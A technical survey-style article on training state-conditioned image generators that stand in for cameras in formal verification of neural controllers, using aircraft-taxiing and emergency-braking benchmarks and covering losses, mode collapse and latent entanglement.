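# State-Conditioned Image Generators for Closed-Loop Verification of Camera-Based Controllers

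## Why a generator takes the camera's place in the loop

A camera-based controller is a neural network that turns a picture into a command, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers have trained such controllers to taxi aircraft, drive cars and fly drones. Before relying on one, people want a proof that it never steers the aircraft off the runway or the car into an obstacle. Several software tools already produce such proofs for controllers that read a few measured numbers (position, speed, heading). They don't work for camera-based controllers because the tools need a mathematical description of every part of the system, and nobody has a formula that turns the position of an aircraft into the picture its camera will take there.

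One way around this problem is to train a second neural network, the generator, to map a physical state to a camera image, usually with a few extra inputs for conditions such as lighting. With the generator in place of the camera, software can analyse every part of the system. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and applied it to an aircraft taxiing down a runway. Much of the later work uses the same example or a car's emergency braking system.

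### One step of the loop

Write s for the state: the few physical quantities that the dynamics update, such as an aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle at which it points away from that line. The camera h turns the state into an image, but the state alone does not fix the image. The environment e covers everything else that shapes the picture, including the sun, the weather, skid marks on the tarmac and the paint on the car ahead. The controller C turns the image into an action, and the dynamics f turn the state and the action into the next state s′. One step of the loop is then

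s′ = f(s, C(h(s, e))).

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses this formulation with different notation. It lets e take a new value at every step, so a run depends on the starting state and a whole sequence of environments. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves e out and treats the camera as a function of the state alone. This makes the problem easier but assumes that a given position always yields the same picture.

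Two of the three functions cause little difficulty. The dynamics f are a few lines of vehicle mechanics, and C is a network whose weights anyone can inspect. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* that f is known and h is not.

### Proofs over sets of states

Simulating a system many times does not prove that it is safe, because failures can be rare. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan show a small system with four operating modes, one of which is reached in only 6 of 5,000 random runs. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

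Verification therefore works with reachable sets. The reachable set at step k contains every state the loop can be in after k steps, from any starting state in a chosen region and under any sequence of environments. If no reachable set up to some time limit contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that limit.

For all but the simplest classes of system, no algorithm can decide in general whether an unsafe state is reachable. Verification tools instead compute an overapproximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is proved safe. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them. Such a failed proof also does not provide an example of a crash.

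A verifier analyzes the neural networks in the loop. It takes a box of inputs, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input, and computes limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed anywhere in that box. For a steering network, these are a lower and an upper limit on the steering angle. The limits tend to be looser for larger boxes, so Katz and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of small box-shaped cells and analyze each one separately. For each cell, the verifier bounds the action. Applying the dynamics to the edges of the cell and of the action range then gives a box containing every possible next state, and every cell that overlaps this box counts as reachable. Repeating this step follows the system through time. A cell is inconclusive if the analysis cannot rule out a path from it to an unsafe state.

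### Why pixels make a bad input set

All of this assumes that the network's inputs form a sensible box. They do for a controller that reads position and heading, because the aircraft is between the runway edges and points within a known angle of straight ahead. For a controller that reads an image, each input is the brightness of one pixel, and the first difficulty is the number of cells. Cutting each of two state variables into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells, which is manageable, but cutting each of the taxiing controller's 128 pixels into just two gives about 3.4 × 10^38.

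A faster computer would not help much, because the box is also the wrong shape. Suppose it is wide enough to contain pictures of the same runway in morning light and at dusk. Each pixel in the box varies independently, so the box also contains every picture that combines morning brightness in some pixels with dusk brightness in the rest. Most of these look like static. A proof over the box would have to cover them all, and would probably fail because of them. Katz and colleagues write that using the right set would require someone to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". Cai and colleagues make the same point about requiring a network to recognise "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". People can understand this requirement, but it has no mathematical content until someone defines the set of images, which depends on the model of the car, the weather and whatever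 else is on the road.

Verification researchers had mostly asked only how far the output could move if every pixel in one image changed by a small amount. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied noise of this kind to the taxiing controller, and their search found sequences of disturbances that drove the aircraft off the runway. This test is useful, but it gives no guarantee, and small independent changes to pixels do not reproduce a skid mark or a change in the light.

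The closed loop raises a further obstacle. "The aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline" is a statement about a state, and no simple condition on pixels corresponds to it. The dynamics also update states, so even with a perfect description of the images at step one, the analysis would produce a set of new states and would need h again to get the images for the next step.

### Joining the generator to the controller

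The 2021 proposal was to replace h with a trained network G(s, z). The input z is a short list of latent variables, extra numbers that stand for whatever changes the picture without being part of the state. Katz and colleagues trained G as a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones with the same state label, and the generator improves until it passes. Since G puts out exactly the kind of image that C takes in, the two join end to end into a single network, and the loop becomes

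s′ = f(s, C(G(s, z))), with z anywhere in a fixed box of latent values.

For the taxiing aircraft, the joined network has four inputs (two state variables and two latents) instead of 128. The latents are included mainly because the aircraft's position along the runway is not part of the state but affects how much of a centreline dash appears in the image. A box over these four inputs describes all positions and headings in a cell, combined with all the variation the latents can express.

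Researchers had already used generative networks to find images on which a driving network fails, but they looked at single moments and not at what the vehicle does next. Others had verified whole loops, but only where they could write down an exact geometric relation between the state and the sensor reading. Joining an image generator to the controller produces a combined system that takes the state as input, so tools for verifying state-based controllers apply. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) turns this into a general definition in which every system has a sensor, and the state-based case is the one where the sensor passes the state through unchanged.

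A generator keeps the input small, but it makes the network to be verified much larger, and the computation still passes through a full image before reaching the action. Cai and colleagues point out that the networks in a 2023 competition for verifying neural control systems generally had a few dozen neurons and up to six layers. The joined taxiing network has eight layers, several of them 256 units wide, and their larger braking example has 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers.

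Any resulting proof applies to the surrogate system, the loop with G in the camera's place, and not to the aircraft. Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the images the generator can produce, and Cai and colleagues write that safety with the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. The proof does not cover real camera images that G never produces. It must also hold for any images G produces that no camera would take, and it may fail because of them. To connect the surrogate to the real system, Ma and colleagues assume that for every state and environment, some latent value brings the generated image within a distance ε of the real one.

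*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) objected that learned stand-ins for the camera had only passed tests on samples. It modelled the camera exactly, as a network with hand-set weights, for a black-and-white scene in which two line segments mark the runway. Exact models need an explicit description of the scene. The basic algorithm in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues) handles around 100 coloured triangles, and the model in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) needs a flat target of known shape that is fully in view. More complex scenes are possible. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes the images visible from a continuous range of camera positions in scenes of up to 750,000 Gaussians (soft coloured blobs that together make up a 3D scene), but it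 still needs a finished model of the place.

### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on learned generators comes from two systems. Each has two state variables, so the grids are small enough to analyze cell by cell.

| | Aircraft taxiing | Emergency braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | crosstrack position p, heading error θ | distance to obstacle d, speed v |
| Grid | p from −11 to 11 m, θ from −30° to 30°, 128 × 128 cells | d from 0 to 60 m, v from 0 to 30 m/s, 100 × 100 cells |
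| Size of a cell | about 0.17 m by 0.47° | 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s |
| Dynamics step | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| New action | once a second | every step |
| Image | 8 × 16 grayscale, from X-Plane 11 | 32 × 32 grayscale or colour, from CARLA |
| Inputs to the original generator | p, θ and two latents | d and four latents |
| Unsafe states | p beyond 10 m on either side | d at or below 0 before the car stops |

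**Aircraft taxiing.** A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls down a runway at 5 m/s in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, with a camera on its right wing. The crosstrack position p is its sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error θ is the angle between its nose and the runway direction. With steering angle φ, speed v = 5 m/s, a distance L = 5 m between front and back wheels, and time step Δt, the dynamics are

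p′ = p + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ.

The controller comes from Julian and colleagues. They reduce each camera frame to a grayscale image of 128 × 256 pixels, divide it into squares of 16 × 16, and average the 16 brightest pixels in each square. The result is an 8 × 16 image in which the painted lines still stand out. A network with three hidden layers and only 32 units in total then estimates p and θ. They kept the network small partly so that a verifier could get through it quickly. The steering angle follows from the two estimates by a fixed rule:

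φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The constants make sense if p is in metres and the angles are in degrees. An aircraft 10 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead then gets a steering angle of 7.4 degrees back towards it. In Cai and colleagues' version, the steering angle changes once a second, so each image sets the steering for 20 steps of the dynamics. The set-up resembles TaxiNet, a larger Boeing system that also has a camera on the right wing and estimates the same two quantities. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examines TaxiNet in the same simulator.

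Katz and colleagues require that the aircraft stay on the runway, whose edges lie 10 m either side of the centreline, and that the controller guide it towards the middle. Cai and colleagues make the second requirement precise by asking that the reachable set settle into a region near the centre that the aircraft then never leaves. Akinwande and colleagues keep only the first requirement, over 16 seconds, for an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. Some of those starts cannot succeed. If the aircraft starts 9.9 m from the centreline and points 10 degrees outward, then under the equations above it crosses the edge within three steps, even if the network estimates both numbers perfectly.

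**Emergency braking.** Cai and colleagues introduced this benchmark to surrogate verification. A car approaches a stationary vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator, and must stop before it hits it. The dynamics are linear:

d′ = d − v Δt

v′ = v − a Δt.

The deceleration a depends on a braking command u between 0 and 1. Akinwande and colleagues take the physical constants from the released model and give a = 2.53 + 5.40u, in m/s², so the car slows even without braking. Cai and colleagues describe the same system with 0.009u + 0.0042, which is the speed lost per step as a fraction of the 30 m/s range.

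The controller has two stages. A perception network estimates the distance d from the image, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, turns that estimate and the car's true speed v into the braking command. The camera therefore supplies only one of the two state variables. The original generator takes d but not v, on the reasonable assumption that a still picture of the car ahead looks the same at any speed. There are two versions, one with grayscale images and a convolutional perception network, the other with colour images and attention layers.

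In this benchmark, too, no controller could make every cell safe, so a complete verification means sorting the cells into safe and unsafe ones. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 m/s every second, so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, in a little under a third of the grid the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes fully from the start.

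## Training an image generator conditioned on state

Training requires camera images, each paired with the state of the vehicle when the camera took it. A simulator can supply these pairs easily, since it can place the vehicle anywhere, render the view and provide the exact state. The generator has to learn from these examples what the camera would record at states in between. It also has to learn that one state can produce many different images.

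Plain regression can interpolate between recorded states, but it can't reproduce the variety of images recorded near a single state. Suppose a network takes only the state as input and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and the recorded image. If half the images near some state show a painted dash of the centreline and half show the gap between dashes, the network minimizes its error by outputting the average, a half-bright dash that no camera would record. Latent inputs don't solve this on their own, because the recorded images aren't labelled with latent values. If the quantity that varies, such as the height of the sun, has been recorded, regression works again, and Akinwande and colleagues train a generator that way. A cGAN avoids the problem by using a second network, the discriminator, to judge whether an image is plausible for its state, so no generated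 image has to match a particular recorded one.

### The two networks and their losses

In each round of training, the discriminator D first receives a batch of real images with their states and a batch of generated images with the states given to the generator G. To make a generated image, the training program picks a state s, samples latent values z from a fixed distribution, and computes G(s, z). For every image, D outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image is real. The program adjusts D's weights to raise this number for real images and lower it for generated ones. It then holds D fixed and adjusts G's weights to raise D's output for generated images.

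The standard losses appear in the work of Ding, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*. With x for a real image, s for its state and E for an average, they are

L_D = −E[log D(x, s)] − E[log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))]

L_G = −E[log D(G(s, z), s)].

The logarithms penalize confident mistakes heavily. A real image adds 0.69 to the discriminator's loss if D assigns it 0.5, and 4.6 if D assigns it 0.01. For a fixed generator, L_D is smallest when D(x, s) = p/(p + q), where p is the probability density of image x at state s under the camera and q is its density under the generator. If the generator matched the camera's distribution of images at every state, p would equal q and the best D would output 0.5 everywhere.

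The discriminator D needs the state as well as the image so that it can learn to reject a view from 5 m left of the centreline when the label is "5 m right". If D received only the image, the generator G could lower its loss by producing a realistic view of the runway from any position, whatever the state.

Katz and colleagues print different formulas. Their generator minimises E[log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))], the original GAN loss, which gives a weak training signal when D easily rejects the generated images. At D = 0.01, its slope with respect to D's raw score (before conversion to a probability) is 0.01, against 0.99 for the loss above. Their discriminator minimises E[log(1 − D(x, s))] + E[log D(G(s, z), s)]. This pushes D in the right directions but rewards confident correct answers without limit, whereas the standard loss penalises confident wrong ones. The code probably uses a more conventional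 loss, since Akinwande and colleagues used it to retrain the network and list the loss as binary cross-entropy, which is the standard L_D.

### Feeding in the state

A convolutional generator enlarges a small block of numbers step by step into an image, so the state has to become part of that block. In the taxiing generator, one layer turns the two latents into a 2 × 1 × 16 block and another turns the two state variables into a 2 × 1 × 496 block. Stacked together, they form the 2 × 1 × 512 starting block. The state therefore supplies 97% of the starting values, which presumably helps keep the geometry of the image tied to the state. In the discriminator, a layer expands the state into an 8 × 16 array, the size of the image, and the network receives this array as a second channel alongside the pixels.

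Cai and colleagues use a simpler arrangement for braking. They join the distance and four latents into a list of five numbers, which a single layer turns into the starting block.

### Why continuous labels are awkward

Researchers developed most cGANs for categories such as "cat" and "dog", each with many example images. A state is a set of real numbers, so almost no two training images have the same state. Katz and colleagues drew 10,000 states uniformly over the region that they later divided into 16,384 cells. This is an average of 0.6 images per cell, and a uniform sample of this size leaves about 54% of the cells with no training image. In those cells, the generator's output, and any proof that uses it, depends entirely on interpolation from images in nearby cells.

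Ding and colleagues identify two difficulties in conditioning an image generator on a continuous label. When a label has few or no training images, the training loss puts almost no constraint on the images generated for it. And the usual encoding of a category, a list with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, requires a finite number of categories. They tested two workarounds. Dividing the labels into intervals and treating each as a category gave images with little variety, while appending the label to the network's inputs as a number gave varied images that did not match the label. On pictures of chairs rotated through a range of 90 degrees, the average error with the appended label was 29.4 degrees. Two angles picked at random from that range differ by 30 degrees on average, so the requested angle had essentially no effect on the output. On a driving dataset labelled with steering angles,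 the average error was 42.8 for appending the label, 31.8 for intervals and 18.4 for their own method.

That method rests on the assumption that images change little when the label changes little. To train D at a target label y, it uses all real images whose labels lie within a distance κ, so the real-image part of the loss becomes

−(1/N_y) Σ log D(x_i, y), summed over the N_y images with |y_i − y| ≤ κ.

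The targets are training labels with a little random noise added, so D and G are also trained on labels that no image has. A softer version uses every image, with a weight of exp(−ν(y_i − y)²) that decreases as its label gets further from the target. Ding and colleagues prove a bound on the discriminator's excess loss that shows the trade-off. One term shrinks as the neighbourhood includes more images, and another grows in proportion to κ because the added images have slightly different labels. The second term matters for verification because, if κ exceeds the width of a cell, training treats images from neighbouring cells as interchangeable, although the proof has to distinguish those cells.

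Their method covers a single continuous label, and the taxiing problem has two. Zheng, Zhang and Zheng (2021), in *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization*, handle several labels at once by penalising a generator whose output changes too fast as the conditions change. *Versatile Auxiliary Regressor with Generative Adversarial network (VAR+GAN)* (2018) instead adds a regression network that estimates the label from each generated image, and includes its error in the generator's loss. Using the controller's own perception network as this regressor would be a mistake in a verification project, because training would then favour images for which the controller estimates the state correctly, making the verification result too optimistic. Akinwande and colleagues guard against this by fitting their generator to images alone and never tuning it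 to the controller.

Uneven data also makes training harder. *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation* (2026) notes that images with any exact label are rare, and it changes how often training draws each example because ordinary batches contain too few examples from sparse regions. Data recorded under a competent controller is similarly uneven because the vehicle rarely visits the edge of the runway, where the safety question is hardest. Sampling states uniformly in a simulator removes the imbalance.

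Katz and colleagues use none of the special losses, but their generator still follows the state. The controller's perception network estimated position and heading about equally well from real and generated images, with similar scatter. Their task is easier than Ding and colleagues' because the images have only 128 pixels, the states cover the region evenly, and position and heading determine most of what the camera records. Their success is therefore weak evidence that plain conditioning would work on larger and more varied scenes.

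### Choosing what to condition on

The generator's inputs should include the state variables that change the image. The latents must account for everything else that changes the image, and state variables that don't affect it can bypass the generator. The two benchmarks illustrate the drawbacks of each choice.

In taxiing, the latents have to account for the position along the runway. Katz and colleagues could have made that position a third state variable, but dividing it into 128 intervals would have increased the grid from 16,384 cells to about 2.1 million. Leaving it out makes a proof harder to obtain. A real aircraft moves forward at a steady 5 m/s, so it passes dashes and gaps in a regular order. The surrogate system does not track its position along the runway, so a proof must hold for every order, including a run in which no dash ever appears.

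For braking, *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the combined network as a map from distance, latents and speed to a braking force. The speed goes directly to the controller rather than through the image generator, so the 10,000 grid cells need only 100 sets of images, one for each distance interval. But this assumes that the speedometer is perfect and that motion does not affect the image. When a car brakes hard, its front dips, which tilts a fixed camera. If the training images included this tilt, the latents would have to account for it, because the generator has no input for braking.

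Ma and colleagues condition their generators on more variables. For lane following in CARLA, the inputs are the sideways distance from the lane centre, the heading error and the car's global x, y and z coordinates. The coordinates can identify which stretch of road to draw, so the latents account for less of the variation between images. A proof must then either fix the coordinates or track them from step to step with the rest of the state. For a drone, the inputs are three position coordinates and a quaternion, four numbers that represent its orientation.

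### The taxiing generator

Katz and colleagues took their 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, starting about 300 metres down the runway. They cropped each image, reduced it to 8 × 16 pixels, and shifted its brightness so that the pixels average 0.5. They left other weather conditions and times of day to future work, so the latents mostly had to account for what changes along those 200 metres.

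Katz and colleagues first trained a deep convolutional GAN (DCGAN), a standard design for image generation, with two latent variables drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Training ran for 750 passes through the data in batches of 256, or about 29,000 updates. GAN training is unstable because each network's updates change what the other must learn, so they took two precautions. They used spectral normalisation to limit how strongly each layer of the discriminator can amplify its input, which keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar images. They also initialised both networks with orthogonal weights and added an orthogonality penalty to the generator, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers.

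The DCGAN produced good images, but most verifiers of the time could not analyse it. They required fully connected layers with piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a replacement that met these requirements, with four hidden layers of 256 units. It has about 232,000 weights, compared with 2.76 million in the DCGAN by Akinwande and colleagues' count.

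They tried two ways of training it. One was to train the small network as a GAN, starting from the discriminator that the DCGAN had already trained. The other was distillation, in which the small network learns to copy the large one. Its loss is

(1/N) Σ [ ‖G_DCGAN(z_i, s_i) − G_MLP(z_i, s_i)‖_p − λ D(G_MLP(z_i, s_i), s_i) ],

where G_MLP is the small network and the program draws each z_i and s_i uniformly from the latent and state ranges. The first term measures how far the copy is from the original image. The second rewards images that the discriminator accepts as real. A coarse search found the best settings to be p = 1, which adds up the absolute differences over all pixels, and λ = 0.007. As printed, the discriminator term can lower the loss by at most 0.007 per image, which is tiny next to a brightness error summed over 128 pixels, so the copying term dominates.

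Distilling the DCGAN into the small network avoids the blur that regression on the camera images would have caused. The DCGAN gives exactly one image for each pair of state and latents, so the small network has a single target for each input and doesn't learn to average a dash with a gap. The DCGAN can also generate new training examples for any state without another run of the flight simulator.

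#### Mode collapse

The small network that Katz and colleagues trained as a GAN appeared to produce only images of the gaps between the centreline dashes. This is mode collapse, a common fault of GANs in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts. The generator's loss, L_G, scores each image separately, and an image of a gap is realistic, so the loss does not directly penalise the absence of dashes. The discriminator should learn that gaps are too common among the generated images and score them lower, but here this was not enough to prevent the collapse.

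The distilled network did not collapse, because its loss penalizes it for every dash that the DCGAN draws and it omits. Katz and colleagues confirmed the difference by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image that each network can produce. They used the distilled network for their proofs.

A collapsed generator is dangerous for verification because a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator omits the dashes, the verifier has fewer images to check and may more easily certify the controller as safe, even though the real camera still records dashes that the proof does not cover. Inspecting individual images will not reveal this fault. Distillation does not remove the risk, because the distilled copy inherits any gap in the original.

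Distillation seems to have reduced image quality very little. Akinwande and colleagues measured a root-mean-square pixel error of about 0.041 for both the DCGAN and the distilled network, on images with brightness from 0 to 1. The comparison is imperfect because the original DCGAN's weights were never released, so they retrained it on part of the data, whereas the distilled network was derived from a DCGAN trained on all 10,000 images, including the test images.

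### Braking, lane-following and drone generators

| Generator | State inputs | Latents in training | Network | Image | Training pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | position, heading | 2, uniform | fully connected, 4 hidden layers of 256 | 8 × 16 gray | 10,000 |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | distance | 4, normal | convolutional | 32 × 32 gray | unpublished |
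| Cai and colleagues, braking | distance | 4, normal | convolutional with self-attention | 32 × 32 colour | unpublished |
| Ma and colleagues, taxiing | position, heading | 10, uniform | fully connected, 4 layers, 256 units per hidden layer | 8 × 16 gray | 20,000 |
| Ma and colleagues, CARLA lanes | position, heading, map coordinates | 10, uniform | as for taxiing | 8 × 16 gray | 20,000 |
| Ma and colleagues, drone | position, orientation | 10, uniform | convolutional | 64 × 64 gray | 20,000 |

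Cai and colleagues had a verifier that supports convolutions, so they could analyse their generators as trained, without distillation. The grayscale generator, which has about 430,000 weights, turns distance and latents into a 2 × 2 block with 128 channels. Four transposed convolutions, layers that spread each value over a patch of a larger array, then enlarge the block to 6, 14, 30 and finally 32 pixels a side.

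The colour version has 3.86 million parameters. It enlarges a 4 × 4 grid with three residual blocks, which are groups of convolutions whose output is added to their input. A self-attention layer before the last block computes each part of the picture from a weighted mix of all the others. Convolutions reach only nearby pixels, so attention can help distant parts of a scene agree with each other. But the weights of the mix depend on the input, which makes the layer hard to bound tightly. When Akinwande and colleagues tried to verify the system built on this generator, the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre processor.

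For path following, Ma and colleagues stay close to the method Katz and colleagues used in 2021. Their taxiing generator has the same image size and layer width but five times as many latents, and it is trained on twice as many pairs, with images from a forward-facing camera instead of one on the wing. An earlier version of their paper describes training in two stages, a convolutional GAN followed by distillation with an absolute-difference loss and an adversarial term. The version published at AAAI in 2026 mentions only the fully connected network. For the drone, they use a convolutional generator, whose images are less precise but, they think, keep the features the controller needs.

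The AAAI version also describes a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise from a random starting point, as a possible generator. All four main experiments use cGANs, and diffusion appears only in a side comparison, with results shown for the X-Plane taxiing task. In that comparison, one network expands a short latent vector into an image-sized array of noise, and the diffusion network predicts the noise to subtract, given the state. Controllers trained with the cGAN earned higher rewards and had better safety bounds. This is weak evidence about full-scale diffusion, because the formula in the paper subtracts noise only once, whereas ordinary diffusion models repeat the step many times. Repeating the step would multiply the size of the network to be verified.

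Their remaining experiment uses a real F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a front camera, in a miniature city. No simulator could supply the states, so Ma and colleagues took 400 photographs and labelled them by hand. They then continued training the CARLA lane-following generator, which had begun with 20,000 pairs, on these photographs. Hand labelling introduces errors that simulated data do not have. If an annotator places the car a few centimetres too far left, the generator learns to draw the wrong view for that position. The discriminator cannot correct the mistake, because it is trained on the same labels.

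## Whether latent variables separate from state

In an ideal generator, the state fixes the geometry of the image, such as where the centreline crosses the frame, and the latents fix its appearance, such as the brightness of the tarmac. Write r(x) for the pose that an image x shows and n(x) for the nuisance factors visible in it. The ideal is then

r(G(s, z)) = s and n(G(s, z)) = m(z),

where m is some function of the latents alone. Entanglement is any departure from this. Either a latent changes the apparent pose, or the state input changes a nuisance factor.

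### What entanglement does to a proof

Suppose one of the taxiing latents mainly controls brightness but also moves the aircraft's apparent position by up to 0.5 m either way. A cell is about 0.17 m wide, so the images generated for it would show positions up to about three cells away. The verifier has to bound the steering over all these images, and the result for that cell may be inconclusive even if the controller reads every image correctly.

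The shift can also make a result too optimistic. Suppose bright images always show the aircraft 0.5 m farther from the centreline than the position in the state input. At p = 9 m, with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, a controller that estimates position correctly from the image steers back by 7.0 degrees instead of 6.7. In bright light, the surrogate system therefore returns to the centreline faster than the real aircraft would. The images generated for that state also include no bright view from 9 m.

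A nuisance factor such as time of day can also become tied to the state through the training data. If someone photographs the left half of the runway in the morning and the right half in the afternoon, the discriminator never receives a real afternoon image from the left. It therefore learns to reject any that the generator produces, and the generator stops producing them. No latent setting then gives an afternoon view from the left, so a proof over the whole latent box does not cover that case.

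The taxiing data include an example of each kind of sampling. *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, the code by Katz, Corso and Strong for a course project on the taxiing problem, describes the images used for the controller as coming from an aircraft that snaked down the entire runway. On each pass, the camera captures a given skid mark from only one sideways position. For the generator, they recorded images at random locations, which breaks the link between sideways position and position along the runway.

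Some correlations between latent variables and state come from the scene itself. If a hangar shades only the left edge of the runway at every hour, a good generator should never shade the right edge. The images alone can't show whether a correlation comes from the scene or from the way someone sampled it.

### How to test for it

A direct test holds the state fixed and varies the latents. For a chosen state s, it draws several hundred latent vectors from the box, generates an image from each, and estimates the pose with a network R trained only on real images. Two numbers summarise the result:

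bias(s) = average over z of R(G(s, z)) − s

spread(s) = standard deviation over z of R(G(s, z)).

Computing the same two numbers for real images taken near s under varied conditions gives a baseline. A clearly larger spread on generated images suggests that the latents change the apparent pose. The spread can be compared with the cell size to judge whether it matters. In taxiing, a spread of 0.5 m matters, but 0.02 m hardly does. Random draws of z can miss a rare bad setting, so a more careful test would search for the z that changes the estimate most, or use a verifier to bound R(G(s, z)) over the whole box.

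R should not be the controller's own perception network. If that network's estimate changes with brightness, either the generated scene has moved or the network misreads bright images. Such a misreading is a fault in the controller, which the proof is supposed to find. A separate estimator reduces the ambiguity without removing it, because two networks trained on similar images can share a weakness.

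The reverse test holds z fixed, varies s, and estimates a nuisance factor. The taxiing data would support this test because, according to Katz and colleagues, each of the 10,000 generator images is also labeled with its position along the runway. A network trained on those labels could show whether images generated with the same z always show the same place on the runway.

I would expect such tests to be routine, but—no.

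None of the main papers on the two benchmarks reports a test that varies the latents at a fixed state and measures the pose in the generated images with an independent estimator. Katz and colleagues compared the states estimated from real and generated images, but they used the controller's network to estimate them and did not vary the latents at a fixed state. Akinwande and colleagues made a similar comparison with every GAN latent at the centre of its range, so their plots can't show how the latents affect the estimates. Geng and colleagues averaged their cGAN's errors over eight latent draws. On their own braking system, the brake command (between 0 and 1) differed from the one for the real image by 0.12 on average. That figure combines a constant error with variation caused by the latents, and it measures the controller's response instead of the pose.

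A problem that Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak submitted to a 2023 competition for neural network verifiers comes closer. It connects an image generator for a braking system to its discriminator, which also estimates the distance to the car ahead. The verifier must prove that, over a small range of distances and latents, the estimate stays within a slightly larger range around the requested distance. Such a proof covers every latent in the range, not just a sample. But the discriminator was trained alongside the generator, so both may have learned the same wrong appearance for a car 20 metres away.

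### Why training cannot fix what a latent means

Even a perfectly trained cGAN can break the second condition. Let G be a generator whose images match the camera's at every state, with z drawn from a fixed distribution P. For each state s, choose a one-to-one map T_s from the latent space to itself that preserves P, meaning that T_s(z) has distribution P whenever z does. Now define a second generator:

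G′(s, z) = G(s, T_s(z)).

At any given state, G and G′ produce the same images with the same probabilities. The discriminator receives one image and one state at a time, so it cannot distinguish the generators, and both get the same loss. However, the same z can produce different images in G and G′, even at the same state.

For example, suppose G has one latent, z, between −1 and 1, and increasing z makes the image brighter at every position. Let T_s(z) = z left of the centreline and −z right of it. In G′, z = 1 then gives a bright image at positions left of the centreline and a dark image at positions right of it. Both sides still have the full range of brightness, so the switch can't be detected from the images or the loss.

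This map jumps at the centreline, and a neural network can only approximate a jump with a steep change. With two latents, no jump is needed. If their joint distribution is unchanged by rotation, as with two independent standard normals, T_s can rotate the latent plane by 9 degrees for every metre the aircraft moves to the right. The rotation totals 180 degrees from one runway edge to the other, so a setting that is bright at the left edge fades smoothly to dark at the right. The taxiing latents are uniform over a square, but a similar map works there, rotating points near the middle and tapering to no rotation at the largest circle that fits inside the square.

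Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem closely related to this argument in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For two or more independent latents, infinitely many maps preserve the latent distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one. Unlabeled images therefore can't determine which set of latents is right. In the surrogate loop the state is labeled, so the theorem applies to the remaining latents, and the map may differ from state to state.

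Among these generators, training may favor those in which a latent variable means the same thing in every state. Gradient descent tends to find fairly simple functions, and such a variable may be simpler to represent than one that rotates as the state changes. However, a proof that relies on this tendency makes an unchecked assumption.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, by Shu, Chen and colleagues (2020), proves that labelling a factor guarantees that the generator's other inputs don't change it, provided that the generator matches the training distribution exactly and the relevant factors are recoverable from the image. With state labels, the latents therefore cannot change the pose, but changing the state may still change the lighting, which is the freedom that T_s uses. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023), which uses learned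 latent spaces to define input sets for verifiers, notes that conditional training can disentangle latent dimensions. For a cGAN conditioned only on state, however, the guarantee from Shu, Chen and colleagues covers the state and not the nuisance factors.

Shu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for pairs of images that share a factor whose value is unlabeled. A simulator can easily produce such pairs by keeping the time of day and the runway position fixed and rendering the view from two sideways positions. The generator would draw both images with the same z, and the discriminator would judge them together. The discriminator could then detect G′, because G′ would pair a bright view from the left with a dark one from the right, which never happens in the real pairs. Another remedy is to tie each latent to a recorded quantity, as Akinwande and colleagues do with the sun's altitude.

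### Variational autoencoders as an alternative

A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead learns its latents by training an encoder, which turns each training image into a small region of latent space, together with a decoder, which reconstructs the image from a point in that region. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that keeps the regions close to a standard normal distribution.

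In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) encode driving images as latent points, label the points with control actions, and build convex regions from the labelled points. They then join the decoder to the controller and verify the controller's output over each region.

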